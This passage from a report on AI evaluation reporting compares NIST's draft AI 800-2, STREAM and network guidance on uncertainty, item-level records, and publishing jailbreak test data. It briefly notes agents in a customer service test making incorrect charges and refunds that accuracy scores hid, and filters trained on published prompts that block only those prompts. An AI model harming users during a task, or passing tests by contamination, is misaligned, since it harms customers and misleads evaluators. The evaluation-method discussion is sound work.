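Several organisations have proposed rules for reporting AI tests. In January 2026, NIST announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a proposed standard for model reports, with advice from 23 experts. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the 2024 exercise under an earlier name, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its guidance still cites the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2.

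| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | STREAM | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capability | Benchmarks of chemical and biological capability | Automated tests, mainly of capability |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or standard errors | Uncertainty measures and number of runs | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
| Item-level records | Consider reporting item-level results; releasing transcripts is an "emerging practice" | One example item and answer | Keep full logs of the model and the judge |
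| Set-up | Document the test settings | Exact model version, active safeguards, prompting methods | Model version, provider, code version, settings, safeguards |

All three expect a measure of uncertainty, which most papers don't provide. NIST has published detailed statistical advice in the separate report by Keller and colleagues. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the NIST draft also warns evaluators not to generalise beyond what a benchmark can support.

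The rules differ more on disclosure. The draft comes closest to letting outsiders run a paired test, though it only asks evaluators to "consider" publishing item-level results. The network guidance tells evaluators to keep their logs, which helps with internal investigations, but doesn't require them to share those logs. Neither STREAM's checklist nor the network guidance asks for an interval for the difference between two systems.

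The STREAM checklist covers how the results led to the conclusions, which the network guidance leaves out. Under the checklist, a report should state which results would have disproved its conclusions, whether the developer pre-registered these conditions, and whether there was notable disagreement over the interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM is for grading the reporting, not the test itself, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks.

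Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft relies too much on average accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They note that agents with equal accuracy can fail in different patterns. They want evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures were.

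These additions matter more for safety measures than for most capability tests. In an average, a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database count as equal failures. The Princeton University researchers also call transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of agents. They had a language model check transcripts from a customer service test against a list of rules, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores didn't reveal. The faults in the UK transcripts support the same recommendation.

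The main weakness of the network guidance for comparing safety measures is its narrow scope. It excludes safeguard and red-team testing (it gives refusal tests as an example), tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover a laboratory comparing two filters on attack success and over-refusal, although much of its advice still applies.

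The guidance suggests using 70 to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported result, which prevents the bias from tuning on test data. But with 500 harmful prompts, this split leaves 100 to 150 for the final comparison, and the standard error of a 10% failure rate grows from 1.3 percentage points to between 2.4 and 3.0. According to a footnote in the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tuning items matters more. Most comparisons of finished filters need little tuning, so they should keep most of their prompts for the test.

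In November 2026, NIST released a draft of further rules, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for superintelligence. The draft covers another kind of study, which measures uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a system. Comments are open until February 22.

### Objections to publishing the records

The most serious objection to publishing records is that some are dangerous. A successful jailbreak and the model's answer could help someone build a weapon. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what to share as an open question, although the network's members agreed that, in principle, others should be able to replicate a result. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED recommends publishing the methods and uncertainty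 but withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

The objection that published data could spread dangerous material applies mainly to prompts and raw outputs. Timing logs and binary scores contain no dangerous instructions. Scores for individual prompts could still help an attacker if the prompts come from a public set, because the attacker could see which requests get past the filter. Replacing the prompts' names with random codes largely solves this. If both systems' results use the same codes and the file includes group labels, others can run a paired or clustered analysis without seeing the prompts.

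Staged access partly addresses the rest. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which presents the early thinking of the industry group's member companies, proposes three levels of disclosure.

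The value of such a statement depends on how thorough the check was. Readers learn little from "We reviewed the results", and would learn more if it said that the reviewers had relabelled 200 random answers from each system and recalculated the difference. Staged access also limits the number of people who might notice a mistake, and the third party may lack the time or expertise to find it.

Once test prompts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and a filter can then block the published prompts while missing similar ones. The network guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they could not have seen in advance.

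Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check whether private prompts are any good. If Chu and colleagues had kept their prompts secret, no outsider could have noticed that a supposedly prohibited request only asked for dating tips. A reasonable compromise is to publish a random sample of the prompts and keep the rest private. If later filters do much better on the published prompts than on the private ones, a likely explanation is that they were trained on the published ones.

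Some experiments can't be rerun because the developer has withdrawn the model. Even a model that is still available may have changed, since providers can serve the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends recording the provider as well as the version. Publishing a model's outputs helps because they may be the only evidence left once it is withdrawn. Including at least one open model in a comparison also helps, because anyone with enough hardware can still run it years later.

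The last objection is the work involved in publishing records, which varies by type of record. Item-level scores take almost none. Ten attempts by each of two filters on 500 prompts make 10,000 rows, which fit in a file smaller than a typical photograph. Raw outputs take more work because someone has to remove private or dangerous material. Agent transcripts take the most work to check. If each of the 6,390 UK transcripts were 10,000 words long, one person reading them full time would need more than two years.

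Reviewers don't have to read every transcript. UK AISI suggests sampling transcripts in a way that puts a statistical limit on how common a fault could be. If a reviewer finds no instance of a fault in 59 randomly chosen transcripts, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 5% of all the transcripts. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French institute in the network recommends that laboratories with few resources first decide what results would change a decision and start with light tests. That is sensible advice on how much to test, but it doesn't justify withholding scores that a laboratory already has.
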